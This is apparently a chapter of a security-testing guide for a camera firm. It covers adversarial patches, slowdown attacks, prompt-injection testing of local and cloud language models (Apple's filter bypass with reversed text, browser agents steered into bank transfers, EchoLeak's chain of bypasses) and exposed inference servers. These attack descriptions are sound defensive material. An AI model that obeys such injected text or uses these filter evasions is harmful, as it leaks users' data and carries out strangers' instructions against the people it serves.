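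### Printed patches and real scenes

A burglar can't edit a camera's pictures, but he can wear or carry a patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead the model that reads them. A patch changes a small area of the picture as much as the attacker likes, instead of changing the whole picture slightly.

*AdvScene* (2026) lists the conditions under which an adversarial patch must still work, including printing, camera noise, and changes in light, distance and viewpoint. Distance alone can remove most of the pattern's detail. A patch that is 200 pixels wide at 2 metres is 40 pixels wide at 10 metres, and if the camera shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width, the patch is only 10 pixels wide when it reaches the detector.

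Attackers prepare for changing views and lighting by averaging over transformations. They apply the patch to many pictures at random rotations, sizes and brightness levels, and adjust it to improve its average performance. Suppose one patch hides a person in 100% of front views and 10% of side views, while another manages 70% and 60%. The averages are 55% and 65%, so the method selects the second patch. The team should use this method too, since testing with a patch designed for a single view would make the detector look safer than it is.

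Averaging helps to make a patch but doesn't settle how well the finished patch works in a particular place. *AdvScene* therefore tests one fixed patch from many controlled viewpoints in a digital reconstruction of a real scene. Other researchers have used physical set-ups:

- *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises earlier work for presenting isolated successes. Its own tests use life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting. This makes patches easy to compare, but a digital screen displays them, so the tests leave out printing.
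- *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) puts printed patches on and around vehicles and films them from about 40 and 60 metres up, in sun and shade, with the vehicles both parked and moving.
- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) runs 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patch works best at 1 to 1.5 metres, which is realistic for a doorbell but not for a camera high on a wall.

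Twenty trials give only a rough estimate. If a patch works in 16 of them, the true success rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The team also needs a control, such as a patch with the same colours in scrambled order, because a detector may miss a person behind any large board. Testing the real patch and the control 20 times each at every combination of four distances, three angles and three kinds of light takes 1,440 walks past the camera, or 24 hours at a minute per walk. One of the lighting conditions should be the camera's infrared night mode, in which a colour pattern may look quite different.

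The best field evidence on complete products comes from cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models by putting stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to keep the cars from recognising them. They tried 30 combinations of sign, attack method, car and the model used to develop the attack, and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when attacks developed on one model were tried on another.

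The difference probably isn't due to badly reproduced attacks. Before the road tests, Wang and colleagues reproduced three attacks on the academic models and got success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, all close to or above the published figures. But one attack worked every time on one car function, although its original paper had reported a success rate below 20%. Laboratory results can therefore overstate or understate how well an attack works on a particular product.

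One likely cause is that the cars remember a sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, the sticker has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments, all independent. A sticker with a 90% chance of working at each moment hides the sign throughout in only 35% of approaches, while a fake sign with a 10% chance at each moment succeeds at least once in 65% of them. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

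The same reasoning applies to the firm's cameras. If a single detection triggers an alert, a patch that hides the burglar in 95% of frames would hide him throughout 30 independent frames only about 21% of the time. Real frames resemble one another, so his chances are probably better. They also improve if the firm requires several detections in a row to reduce false alarms. The team should therefore count the walks that end without an alert as well as the frames in which the detector misses the person.

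Some researchers report that attacks that work digitally also work in the physical world. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes consistently high success rates after printing its patches and filming them in real scenes. This doesn't contradict the car tests, because a patch can still work after printing but fail against an unfamiliar model or a product with a memory. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) recommends testing new attacks on a wider range of models, including more robust ones. The firm mainly needs to know about its own camera, so it has to test that camera.

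### Slowing a model or draining its battery

A correct alert may still be useless if it arrives after the burglar has left. Attacks on speed slow a system down by exploiting the parts whose workload depends on what is in the picture.

Many detectors draw several boxes around the same object and then compare the boxes to remove duplicates. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) explains that attackers try to raise the confidence of most boxes above the threshold for this step. Checking every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 200 million for 20,000. *Overload* (2023) used this attack on a Jetson NX, another small Nvidia computer, against two detectors that normally took about 16.4 and 11.5 milliseconds per picture. Under attack, they took roughly 13 and 11 times as long.

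The study by Monteuuis and colleagues casts doubt on how practical such attacks are. They tried four of them on 15 detectors from the widely used YOLO family, and the attacks didn't transfer between versions or sizes. From separate measurements on seven hardware platforms, they concluded that removing duplicate boxes on a GPU couldn't exceed time limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds, because the detectors pass too few boxes to that step. On a CPU, an attack on the older YOLOv5 could still make the step take two seconds. A shop's recorder without a GPU is therefore a better target than one with a GPU.

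Some newer detectors don't need to remove duplicates, but the false objects can still slow the tracker, the software that follows each object from frame to frame. In *TrackFlood*, the detectors' own speed hardly changed. With ε at 8 and the common tracker ByteTrack, total processing took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long, and every frame met its 33-millisecond deadline. With ε at 32, a much larger change, one combination took 13.54 times as long and missed every deadline.

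These were digital attacks. Gu and colleagues also describe attacks that use a projector to shine patterns into the scene. One of these attacks caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. A burglar could in principle use this method, but the projector would make him easier to notice.

Energy attacks can also target accelerators that save power by skipping multiplications by zero. An input or a model that produces fewer zeros makes these accelerators use more energy. Altered pictures seem to have little effect. The survey cites a study that measured an increase of at most about 3% on image classifiers and couldn't reproduce earlier results. Tampering with the training data may work better. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe such an attack on phone chips, but they give the extra battery use as 25% in a table and 14% to 21% in the text. Huang and colleagues point out that the attack may not work on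 an accelerator that doesn't skip zeros.

Processing time and energy use can grow much faster when one model's output creates work for others. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, attacked chains of models by steering pictures towards the steps that need the most computation. The time per frame rose from 45 milliseconds to 13.6 seconds in a traffic system, and the energy per picture rose from 0.04 to 1,720 joules in a wildlife camera system. Their five basic systems used untrained weights, so these figures are weak evidence about real products. They also built a more realistic traffic system with limited queues between models, which kept up its speed under attack only by discarding 96.7% of the detections.

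The team should first record how long each step takes on ordinary pictures. If a step normally takes a share *f* of the total time and an attack makes it *A* times slower, the total becomes

1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

times as long, provided the steps run one after another. Suppose the camera takes 50 milliseconds per picture, of which 5 go to removing duplicates, and it has to finish within 100. Making that step five times slower raises the total to 70 milliseconds, which is harmless. Making it 20 times slower raises the total to 145, and the camera misses its deadline. An impressive figure for one step may therefore mean little for the product. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that slowed a tracker by an average of 454 times but the whole camera system by only 28 times.

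The team reports the highest latency, the time within which 99% of pictures finish, and the share that miss the deadline, for both attacked and ordinary pictures. The ordinary set should include crowded scenes, because a busy street slows the camera even without an attack. The highest latency is only the worst the team has found, and proving an upper limit requires a separate analysis of the software and hardware. The team should also test a camera that has been running in the sun, since a hot chip may slow itself down.

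Energy per inference is the extra power the camera draws during an inference multiplied by the time the inference takes. At 2 watts, a 50-millisecond inference uses 0.1 joules and a 200-millisecond inference uses 0.4. For a camera that makes 20,000 inferences a day on a 60,000-joule battery, slowing each inference from 50 to 200 milliseconds would cut battery life from 30 days to 7.5, ignoring all other uses. Energy use also rises in proportion to the number of inferences, so if movement wakes the camera, someone could drain the battery by keeping an object moving in view, such as a balloon on a string.

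Limiting the number of objects is a simple defence, but the limit has to apply before the step that takes the most computation. According to the survey, a popular YOLO setting limits how many boxes remain after the detector removes duplicates. This reduces the tracker's work on each frame but not the work of comparing boxes. Limits can also discard real objects. In *TrackFlood*, a limit that almost eliminated the slowdown for one detector kept only 42% of its detections on unaltered video. The firm should test any limit on its most crowded footage, with and without an attack.

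### How much priority do these tests deserve?

When Huang and colleagues call attacks through the input less practical, they have phones in mind, whose owners choose what to photograph and may notice if somebody interferes. Neither point has much force for a camera in public view, because strangers choose what to put in front of it. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign or wear a printed shirt past a doorbell. They don't need the owner's phone, and the owner may never know they tried. The firm should therefore ask who controls what each sensor picks up, including microphones. (A sign with written instructions for a language model is a different attack and needs different tests.)

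The car tests are a better reason to give patches lower priority, because most of the attacks failed even though the researchers could put stickers wherever they liked. But those results came from other products, and a patch that works on one of the firm's cameras may work on all 200,000. The digital tests and a few days of walking past a camera cost far less than the $60,000 laboratory test, so the firm should do them first.

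If the detector fails, the literature on local models offers little help. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that adversarial attacks make up about a third of the attack papers in their review, but they found no matching defence papers. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because according to the review, FakeNN, a defence against model theft, also addresses adversarial attacks. They could also easily have missed relevant work, because they searched for defence papers using terms such as "obfuscation" and "trusted execution" but not "adversarial training" or "robustness".

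The firm can look to general research on image models for defences, starting with adversarial training. It could also add a heat sensor, so that a burglar would have to fool two sensors at once. After either change, the firm would need to repeat the walking tests with patches redesigned for the new system.

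## Testing language models with hostile text, on the device and in the cloud

The camera firm's summariser and cloud model both read strangers' words, spoken at the door or visible in stored footage. To test for prompt injection, the team includes instructions in those words and counts how often the system follows them. The team also tests direct injection, in which a customer types the hostile instruction into the chat.

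The team first lists every source of text each model reads and everything the model's output can trigger. It then chooses attack goals whose success a program can check. It runs a fixed set of attacks, followed by attacks adapted to the system's defences, and repeats each one because a language model can answer the same prompt differently.

### What the model reads and what its output triggers

The summariser reads the detector's labels, the transcript and the names owners give their cameras. The cloud model reads the customer's question, earlier messages in the conversation, clip titles and any text visible in the footage.

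Other products can receive hostile text from less obvious sources. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, includes attacks placed in a bug report on a public code site, a spreadsheet cell and a PDF of setup instructions. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a flaw, since fixed, that let attackers reach one of Google's Gemini assistants through log entries. If the firm gives its support staff an assistant that reads diagnostic logs, it will need to test those logs too.

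The second list includes the model's tools. The cloud model can search footage and open clips, and the firm plans to let it email a clip to any address the customer names.

A model's output can also have effects even when the model doesn't use a tool. In the spreadsheet case, the model wrote a sequence of characters, and the macOS Terminal program that displayed them treated them as a command and sent the user's data in a network request. An app that loads images mentioned in an answer could leak data similarly. The list should therefore include the software that displays the answer.

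### Goals that a program can check

The team needs to define success for each goal in a way that doesn't depend on a tester's opinion. For example, it could put a clip titled "heron 4471" in a test household's store, then try to get the system to reveal that title to someone else. A program would search everything that leaves the system for the phrase, including reversed and encoded forms. For an attack on the email tool, the program would check whether the tool tried to send anything to the tester's address.

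OWASP recommends giving each attack its own check for success and, for harmful actions, looking for the action itself instead of scanning the model's answer. One of its examples asks for a phone number and counts any series of digits as a success. Checking for a planted secret is more reliable, since an answer that merely contains a date won't be counted as a success.

For each attempt, the team should also record whether the text reached the model, whether the model attempted to follow the instruction, and whether anything outside the model stopped the attempt. A spoken instruction may fail because the speech recogniser misheard it, which is no evidence that the summariser would have resisted it.

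The same test run should include ordinary requests, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

### Fixed cases and adapted attacks

A fixed set of attacks takes little effort to run and makes versions easy to compare. OWASP advises starting with a published collection and tailoring it to the product. For the cloud model, trying to get another household's clips is a more useful test than requesting a rude poem. Testers should send the attacks through the same filters as real traffic.

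A good score on a fixed set of attacks can greatly overstate how well a defence works. The developers may have seen the same attacks, or similar ones, while building it. Google, for example, says that it trains Gemini on known attacks. This is sensible, but a test with those attacks then measures how well the model learned them. A real attacker can also adapt to the defence, as with the image filters described earlier. In October 2025, researchers reported that adapted attacks broke most of the published defences they tested, including some that had scored very well in their developers' own tests.

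To adapt an attack, testers usually have a second language model write a hostile text, run it through the system, and use the result to write a better one. The team sets a limit on this search. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists several measures of effort to record besides the success rate, including the number of prompts, the number of conversational turns and the time taken. An attack that needs 40 turns may be practical for a customer chatting with the cloud model, but not for a visitor at the door, who gets only a sentence or two.

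The search can also mislead the testers, because some texts will succeed by luck. If they try 200 texts five times each, and every text has a true success rate of 5%, four or five texts will probably succeed at least twice and so appear to work at least 40% of the time. The team should therefore rerun the best texts and report only the new results.

### How many tries are enough

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack reached its stated goal. Even if an attack never succeeds in the test, its true rate may be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

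*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If an attack fails in all of 100 tries, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 3%. An attack with a true rate of 1% has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries, so a team that wants to find such attacks needs about 300 tries.

When some attempts succeed, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. With an observed rate *r* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

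(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

A result of 76 in 100 gives a range of about 67% to 83%. With 760 in 1,000, the range narrows to about 73% to 79%.

These formulas assume independent attempts, but repeated runs of one text are not independent evidence about other texts. Suppose the team runs 20 texts five times each, and one text succeeds every time while the rest always fail. The test found one working text in 20, for which the interval is about 1% to 24%. Treating the result as 5 successes in 100 would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about 2% to 11%. To learn about attacks in general, the team should use more of its runs on new texts than on repeats.

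A low success rate can still be serious if the attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which people attacked AI agents. Hiding the instruction in legitimate-looking content worked in 3.4% of 103,305 attempts, or about 3,500 times. Ordering the agent to break its rules also worked 3.4% of the time, as did impersonating the user or an authority. These rates are averages over many competitors, so the best attackers may have done much better.

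### Apple's local model

RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, tested the small language model that Apple builds into its operating systems. Apps send text to this model through the operating system and apparently cannot read its weights. According to RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, one filter seems to check the input before the model runs, and another checks the output before the app receives it.

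For the attack, the researchers used an optimisation method to find a string of apparent gibberish that makes the model follow any instruction they put inside it, even when ordinary text surrounds the string. To get past the filters, they wrote the forbidden words backwards and added a formatting character that reverses the letters on the screen, so the filters processed the backwards text but a user would see a normal sentence.

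For each test, the researchers randomly chose a task for the app, an offensive sentence for the model to produce and a Wikipedia passage to surround the attack. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 tests. The interval of 67% to 83% therefore applies to this attack, with these kinds of tasks and sentences, on the version they tested.

The goal of these tests was to display an offensive sentence. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* warns that attackers might also have reached health data or family videos through vulnerable apps, but the 100 tests didn't cover this. RSAC also estimated that 100,000 to 1 million people used such apps, based on the number of App Store reviews and the assumption that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one.

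RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025 and has seen no sign that criminals used it. Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026. RSAC gives no success rate for the updated systems, so the 76% figure applies only to earlier ones. A developer who relies on the update should also test it with other ways of disguising hostile text, because a filter that detects reversed text may miss them.

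### Chrome's built-in model

Since version 148, released in May 2026, Chrome has let web pages use a language model that runs inside the browser. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* reports that any HTTPS website can run the model without a consent prompt, a usage indicator or a rate limit. However, according to MDN's *Prompt API*, the user must have interacted with the page recently, and a permissions policy can block access.

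A website that calls the model gets little more than a text generator, but the danger is greater when a browser extension connects the model to the user's other tabs. Mint Security's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* tests two simple extensions, built for the purpose, that read every page the user visited and let the model fill in forms, click buttons and send web requests.

In one demonstration, a hostile comment under a news article caused an agent to transfer money from a bank page open in another tab. In another, a comment caused an agent to send information about the user's other tabs to the testers' server. The user didn't have to approve either action. The bank page completed the transfer after one click, but many real banks ask for further confirmation.

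One kind of injection failed in all five tries, and others succeeded in all five. By the formula above, the true success rate could be as high as 45% for the first kind and as low as 55% for the others. The test is good evidence that the attack is possible, but it can't establish how often it would work.

Mint Security also found no flaw in Chrome itself and attacked only its own extensions, which had no outside users, but it argues that commercial browser agents have the same basic weakness. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reports that researchers found four of seven popular AI browsers vulnerable to attacks that made them leak personal data.

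### EchoLeak, a cloud case

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An attacker could obtain company data by sending an employee one email. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything.

Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, analyse how the attack combined several bypasses. It crossed four trust boundaries:

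| Boundary | Protection | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sender to Copilot | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email's wording got past it |
| Email to internal documents | No reliable separation inside the prompt | The model applied the email's instructions to the documents |
| Model's answer to the display | Software that removes outside links | It missed a less common way of writing them |
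| Display to the internet | A list of approved addresses | An approved Microsoft service passed the request on |

Copilot's ordinary access controls didn't prevent the leak, because the employee was allowed to read the documents. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) calls the failure at the second boundary an "LLM Scope Violation". The model used the employee's access to carry out a stranger's instructions.

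An earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, also began with an email and placed private data in a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) explains that the user had to click the link. EchoLeak needed no click because the display software automatically loaded an image from the attacker's link. A team that tested only the model's wording would have missed this difference.

Two kinds of test could have exposed the problem. In the first, the tester plants a secret in one document, sends an email from outside, asks Copilot ordinary questions and watches for the secret in network traffic. In the second, the tester skips the model and gives the display software many kinds of links to see which ones cause a request. This test gives the same results every time, so it needs far fewer repeats. OWASP recommends a similar direct test of the software that checks an agent's tool calls.

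Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that customers didn't have to do anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

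### Local and hosted models as test targets

| | Local model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tries | Limited by the tester's hardware | Limited by cost and the provider's rate limits |
| Keeping the version fixed | Possible if the tester can stop updates | Usually up to the provider |
| Versions in use | Often many | Usually few at a time |
| Filters | Those in the app and operating system | Also those on the provider's servers, which the tester may not see |
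| Logs | Few, unless the app keeps them | The provider's, with only part visible to the customer |

The firm can copy the summariser to a test phone, turn off updates and run attacks overnight. At three seconds per run, 10,000 runs take a little over eight hours. If the cloud service allowed 1,000 test requests a day, the same test would take ten days, and the provider might change the model or a filter during that time.

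Attackers can practise just as freely on their own phones, then use the finished attack once on somebody else's.

But a result from one phone may not apply to all customers. Some will have an older app or operating system, and the runtime may behave differently on another chip. Chrome also updates its model over time, and Google's *The Prompt API* notes that the model's size can vary with these updates. The team should test the most common combinations of app, system and hardware, plus the oldest it still supports.

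A test result from a hosted system needs a date, and a version if the provider gives one. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, the public vulnerability record for EchoLeak, gives only a dash for the affected version, so a later reader can't use a version number to tell whether a test took place before the fix.

To detect silent updates, the firm can run the same small test every day. If 200 attempts normally produce about four successes and one day they produce 16, something has probably changed. A fixed set works well here because the team only has to compare the model with its own earlier results.

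Logs can be incomplete both on the device and in the cloud. Mint Security notes that Chrome's local model leaves no record with the provider. Lucas (2026) adds in *Living off the Local Model* that an attacker who already controls a computer can use the browser's model without network monitoring revealing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a cloud attack, ShadowLeak, in which an instruction hidden in an email caused ChatGPT's research agent to send inbox data to an attacker. The request came from the provider's servers, so the customer's logs might not have shown it.

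### What the testing tools measure

Garak and PyRIT are well-known open-source tools for attacking language models automatically. Garak, from Nvidia, is a scanner that sends a large library of prepared attacks, applies a detector to each answer and reports how often each type of attack succeeded. PyRIT, from Microsoft, lets testers build their own attacks by choosing a goal, a way of disguising or rewriting the attack, and a method of scoring the answers. It can also use another model to carry on a conversation with the target.

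Neither tool can determine which failures matter in a particular product. Garak might find that the cloud model repeats forbidden phrases without testing whether it opens another household's clips. PyRIT can test for that access, but only after the team has connected it to the product and written the check.

Researchers have built test sets with simulated tasks for systems that use tools. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which covers agents connected to business software, cites several earlier test sets, including AgentDojo and WASP.

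| Tool or test set | What it mainly measures | What the firm would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Garak | Failure rate for each type of prepared attack | Attacks on its own data and tools |
| PyRIT | Whether an attack reaches a chosen goal, including over several turns | The goal, the connection to the product and a reliable check |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent obeys injected instructions, and whether it still completes the user's task | Its own tools and permissions |
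| WASP | How far an injected instruction gets with an agent that uses websites | Its own pages and accounts |
| AgentRedBench | Attacks that change during the test, on agents connected to business software | Connections to its own services |

Success rates from different tools are not comparable. In one tool, 2% may be the share of prepared prompts that produced a bad sentence, while in another it may be the share of full attacks that moved data out of the system.

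Many tools can use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes matter most when successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks work, and the judge catches all 10 but also counts 2% of the other 990 as successes. The tool would report about 30 successes, three times the true number. The team should check every reported success by hand, along with a sample of the failures. They can avoid most of this checking by planting a secret for the attacks to extract and searching the output for it.

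### Filters or limits

A filter is meant to recognise hostile text or stop the model from following it, while a limit restricts what can happen if the model follows it anyway.

Filters leave the product's features intact and stop many simple attacks, but their error rates can vary a lot with the model and settings. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) tests a detector that uses a language model's internal layers. Against one group of attacks on Llama 3 8B, the detector missed less than 0.4% of the attacks but flagged 4.75% to 7.8% of harmless inputs. On Llama 3.1 8B, it flagged 1.2% to 3.4% of harmless inputs but missed about 3% to 22% of attacks, depending on the settings. If the summariser handled 200,000 ordinary summaries a day, a 3% false alarm rate would block 6,000 of them.

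Google describes agents that read the web as "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. Chrome's agent therefore has a separate model that checks each action before the browser carries it out. This adds protection, but the checker is also a model, so testers need to adapt attacks to it as well.

Limiting what a system can do can protect it even when it fails to recognise hostile wording. Willison (2025), commenting on EchoLeak, describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. Amazon, for instance, fixed a leak in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI*. Mint Security recommends replacing general tools such as "click" with narrow ones, and requiring a person's approval for actions such as payments.

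Limits can fail too. EchoLeak got past a list of approved addresses because one approved service forwarded requests elsewhere. People may also approve an action without reading it, especially if they are asked often. But a team can test a limit directly by sending forbidden requests to the software that enforces it, and a correct check will refuse them however the attacker words the prompt. This makes limits the better main defence for actions and private data, with filters as an extra layer.

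The firm's planned email tool would give the cloud model all three parts of Willison's trifecta. The firm could restrict the tool to sending clips to the account holder's registered address. The footage store should also check who owns each clip, so that the model can't open another household's footage no matter what a customer types.

The summariser has no tools, but a false summary could still be harmful. For example, a visitor might get it to write that nobody came to the door. The app can reduce this risk by listing the detector's events beside the summary and displaying the summary as plain text without links or images. The team would still have to test how often a spoken instruction produces a false summary, because limiting the model's tools doesn't prevent it from writing one.

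## Testing inference servers that an organisation runs itself

Microsoft did all the work of fixing EchoLeak, but an organisation that runs its own model has to find the affected machines, install the fix and check that it worked.

The camera firm runs several inference servers of its own. An office server uses an open-weight language model, whose weights anyone can download, to search old support tickets. In the factory, a model that inspects lenses runs on a gateway, a small computer that links the factory's machines to the network. Some engineers also run models on their workstations, and every shop with a recorder has a server to look after.

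The team starts by finding every server that can run a model. It then checks who can reach each one, which version it runs, how it loads model files and how it handles very large requests.

### Finding every server

Many organisations use Ollama, a free program for running language models. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that changing one setting opens it to the network. An engineer who wants to reach the model from a laptop could make this change in a minute without telling anyone.

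The team scans the usual ports on the internal network, such as 11434 for Ollama, and requests a list of models from any service that responds. This scan misses servers that use other ports or accept only local connections, so the team also lists the programs running on each machine and searches network logs for large downloads from model libraries.

Factory equipment may not be on the firm's network. According to Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026), the scanning company Censys counted about 134,000 industrial control systems on the public internet in early 2026. Roughly 70% were on consumer and mobile networks, often behind cellular modems. A scan of the firm's registered addresses would miss a gateway connected this way, but the firm might find it by checking its SIM card bills.

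The scan needs repeating more than once a year. Censys found two exposed control panels for OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI agent, six days after the first release that included the panel. Less than three months later, it found 85,478.

The team should also look for services that run beside the model, because checking only the port that answers prompts would miss them. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 2,000 servers publishing GPU measurements to the internet without requiring a login. Vulners' *CVE-2026-34159 llama.cpp* describes a flaw in older versions of llama.cpp, a widely used inference library. The flaw is in the service that lets one machine compute for another, and it let anyone who could connect read and change the service's memory.

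### Who can reach a server

To test a server from outside, a tester uses a phone's mobile connection to request the list of models. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, a German guide by Cornelißen (2026), notes that a valid answer means the server is open, even if the list is empty. A timeout is less conclusive, because the server may still answer on another port, over IPv6 or through a tunnel. The tester repeats the request from the guest Wi-Fi and from an ordinary office laptop.

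Testers need to try connecting to the server, not just read the firewall's settings. Docker, a common tool for packaging and running programs, can send traffic past the Linux firewall ufw. If an administrator starts Ollama using the Docker command from its documentation, the port may be open to the internet even though ufw has a rule to block it.

Ollama's local interface has no login, so anyone who can reach it can use, add, copy or create models. The usual remedy is a reverse proxy, a program that asks for a login and forwards approved requests to the server. The tester checks that the proxy refuses requests without a password, that nobody can bypass it by connecting directly to Ollama's port, and that an ordinary user's account can't load a new model.

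An attacker outside the firm may also get in through an employee's browser. In *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack*, Cross (2026) describes a flaw in how Nvidia's agent software set up Ollama on Windows. The software made Ollama accept connections from other machines, which disabled a check on where requests came from. A malicious web page could then use DNS rebinding, which switches the page's domain name to a local machine's address so that the browser lets the page communicate with the model server. The attacker could plant hidden instructions that stayed in the model for every later conversation. A tester should therefore try to reach the server from a web page on a test domain as well as from a phone.

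### What internet-wide scans have found

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers vary widely. SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 over 293 days, but they saw 36% of these only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Cornelißen reports that a single scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found 7,675.

These figures don't show that the problem has shrunk. A count over 293 days includes servers that were online for only an hour, and it may include the same home computer under several addresses. Scans also differ in what they count as an open server. In September 2025, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted about 10,600 public servers, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test prompts. Insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* later found about 25,000.

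Rapid7's scan found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of the 7,675 servers left open (54.8%). The signs were in the servers' lists of models. Some entries looked like markers left by people testing whether the server would run commands, and 1,817 servers listed models loaded from a bare internet address. On 55 servers, entries contained encoded paths to files such as password lists, though this doesn't prove that anyone read the files.

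Attackers have also used such servers to mine cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a campaign that researchers began tracking in April 2026. Most of the victims appeared to run vulnerable versions of open-source AI services such as Ollama and LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to different models. LiteLLM's developers had released a fix in April for the flaw that the attackers probably used.

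The camera firm can compare the models on each server with its own records. A match doesn't prove that nobody broke in, because an intruder can delete entries. If the team finds a model it can't explain, Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting the server and saving its logs and model list before deleting anything, then replacing every password and key it held and reinstalling it.

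### Checking versions against known flaws

The team records the version of each server program and of the libraries inside it. Ollama and the desktop program LM Studio both use llama.cpp, so a flaw in that library can affect products that the security advisory doesn't name. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, can confirm the version on machines that support it.

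Vulnerability databases can lag behind fixes. A flaw called Bleeding Llama let strangers read an Ollama server's memory, including API keys and other users' conversations, with three requests. According to NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026), the fixed version, 0.17.1, was released on 25 February 2026 and the flaw was publicly disclosed on 5 May. trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama* gives 1 May as the release date. Both say the patch notes didn't make the release's importance clear. If the earlier date is right, an organisation that waited for a public warning stayed exposed for 69 days after it could have updated.

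Some flaws never enter the databases. Techtimes' *llama.cpp GGUF Parser Flaws* reports that someone posted six flaws to a security mailing list in May 2026 without CVE numbers, the public identifiers that most scanners rely on. The firm should therefore install new releases of its inference software promptly, even if a scanner finds no flaw in the old one.

Developers can also copy a flaw from one product to another. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces one to Meta's Llama Stack, which accepted network messages without a login and unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded. Anyone who could send the server a message could therefore run code on it. Oligo found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

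Meta, Nvidia, vLLM and Modular fixed the problem in different ways. When Oligo published its account, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2025) lists severity scores of both 6.3 and 9.3 for the original flaw, so the scores would have been a poor guide to urgency. A team that builds on one of these projects can search the code for pickle calls on network data, then check which machines can connect to the ports that receive that data.

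In August 2025, the security company Wiz described a chain of three flaws in Triton, Nvidia's general-purpose inference server. An error message revealed the name of a private area of shared memory, and Triton then let outside callers use that area by supplying its name. Together, the flaws could let someone without a login take over the server. Testers should check error messages for internal names and addresses, even when the server has correctly refused the request.

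### Ten flaws in llama.cpp

*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026), written to accompany a talk at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, describes ten flaws in llama.cpp. Tokarev and Itach looked for places where one part of the program passes data to another that manages memory manually. These included the Android interface, the library's bundled web server (llama-server) and the code that reads model files.

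Two of the flaws are use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Both involve an option that unloads the model when llama-server has been idle for a set time. When a request arrives, the server confirms that the model is loaded. While the server is still reading a long request, another part of the program treats the server as idle and releases the model's memory. The server then tries to use that memory to process the request, but the memory may already hold something else.

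Tokarev and Itach showed that an attacker could fill the freed memory with chosen data and so control an address that the server read from. This worked about once in 100 attempts, and they did not take the attack further. To run their own code, they would still have had to find the program's location in memory and build a fake object that survived the server's next steps. They report that they did run code through a different flaw, in older Android sample code.

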